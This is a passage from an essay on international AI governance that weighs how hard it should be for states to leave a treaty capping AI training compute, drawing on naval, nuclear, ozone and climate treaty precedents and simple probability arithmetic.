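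This reasoning is about protecting the country that wants to leave, but a notice period also has to protect those that stay. A member with idle chips could prepare during the four months and start a forbidden training run the day they ended. The others might need longer to respond, especially early in an agreement, before the response window shrinks. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. But Japan ended that treaty by giving notice at the first opportunity.

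The five-year term would also let a government that wanted the cap to end refuse every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. The agreement should instead continue unless a large majority votes to end it. Finke also considers only when to raise the cap. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, it would fall 243-fold in five years, so members would need a procedure for lowering the cap long before they had to decide whether to raise it.

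### Easy or hard exit

Easy exit can persuade more states to join. Suppose a government gains 3 units of benefit a year from membership, but would lose 10 a year if it had to stay after a rival outside the treaty caught up. If it sees a 30% chance of that, permanent membership is worth −0.9 (0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 10), and it refuses to sign. If it could leave without penalty, membership would be worth 2.1. Finke adds that a state with no acceptable way out is more likely to cheat. When a state withdraws openly, other countries at least know to prepare. Russia instead stayed in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty while it developed a banned missile.

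Making an agreement hard to leave lets the other members rely on it. If an agreement needs all five of its leading members, and each has an independent 5% chance of leaving in any year, the chance that it lasts ten years is 0.95⁵⁰, or 8%. If making it harder to leave cuts each member's yearly chance of leaving to 1%, the agreement's chance of lasting ten years rises to 61%. Governments that expect an agreement to collapse also have a reason to keep their own programmes ready, which makes a collapse more dangerous.

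The case for making withdrawal difficult is stronger when a technology could give the first country to leave a decisive advantage. But a treaty can't physically stop a great power from leaving, so the text should allow withdrawal and make it slow, visible and burdensome. The notice period should be longer than the other members need to respond, and inspectors should keep full access until it ends. Equipment that a member obtained through the agreement should stay under inspection after that member leaves.

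The economic consequences of leaving an agreement may matter more than the legal procedure. Any country can leave the Montreal Protocol with a year's notice and without giving a reason, but it would then face restrictions on trade with members, and none has left. The Paris Agreement has a nearly identical exit clause but no such restrictions, and the United States has left it twice. Cutting greenhouse gases also costs far more than replacing CFCs, so the trade rules can't explain the whole difference. An AI agreement could penalize leaving in a similar way by restricting sales of advanced chips to non-members, provided that the countries that make the chips are members.
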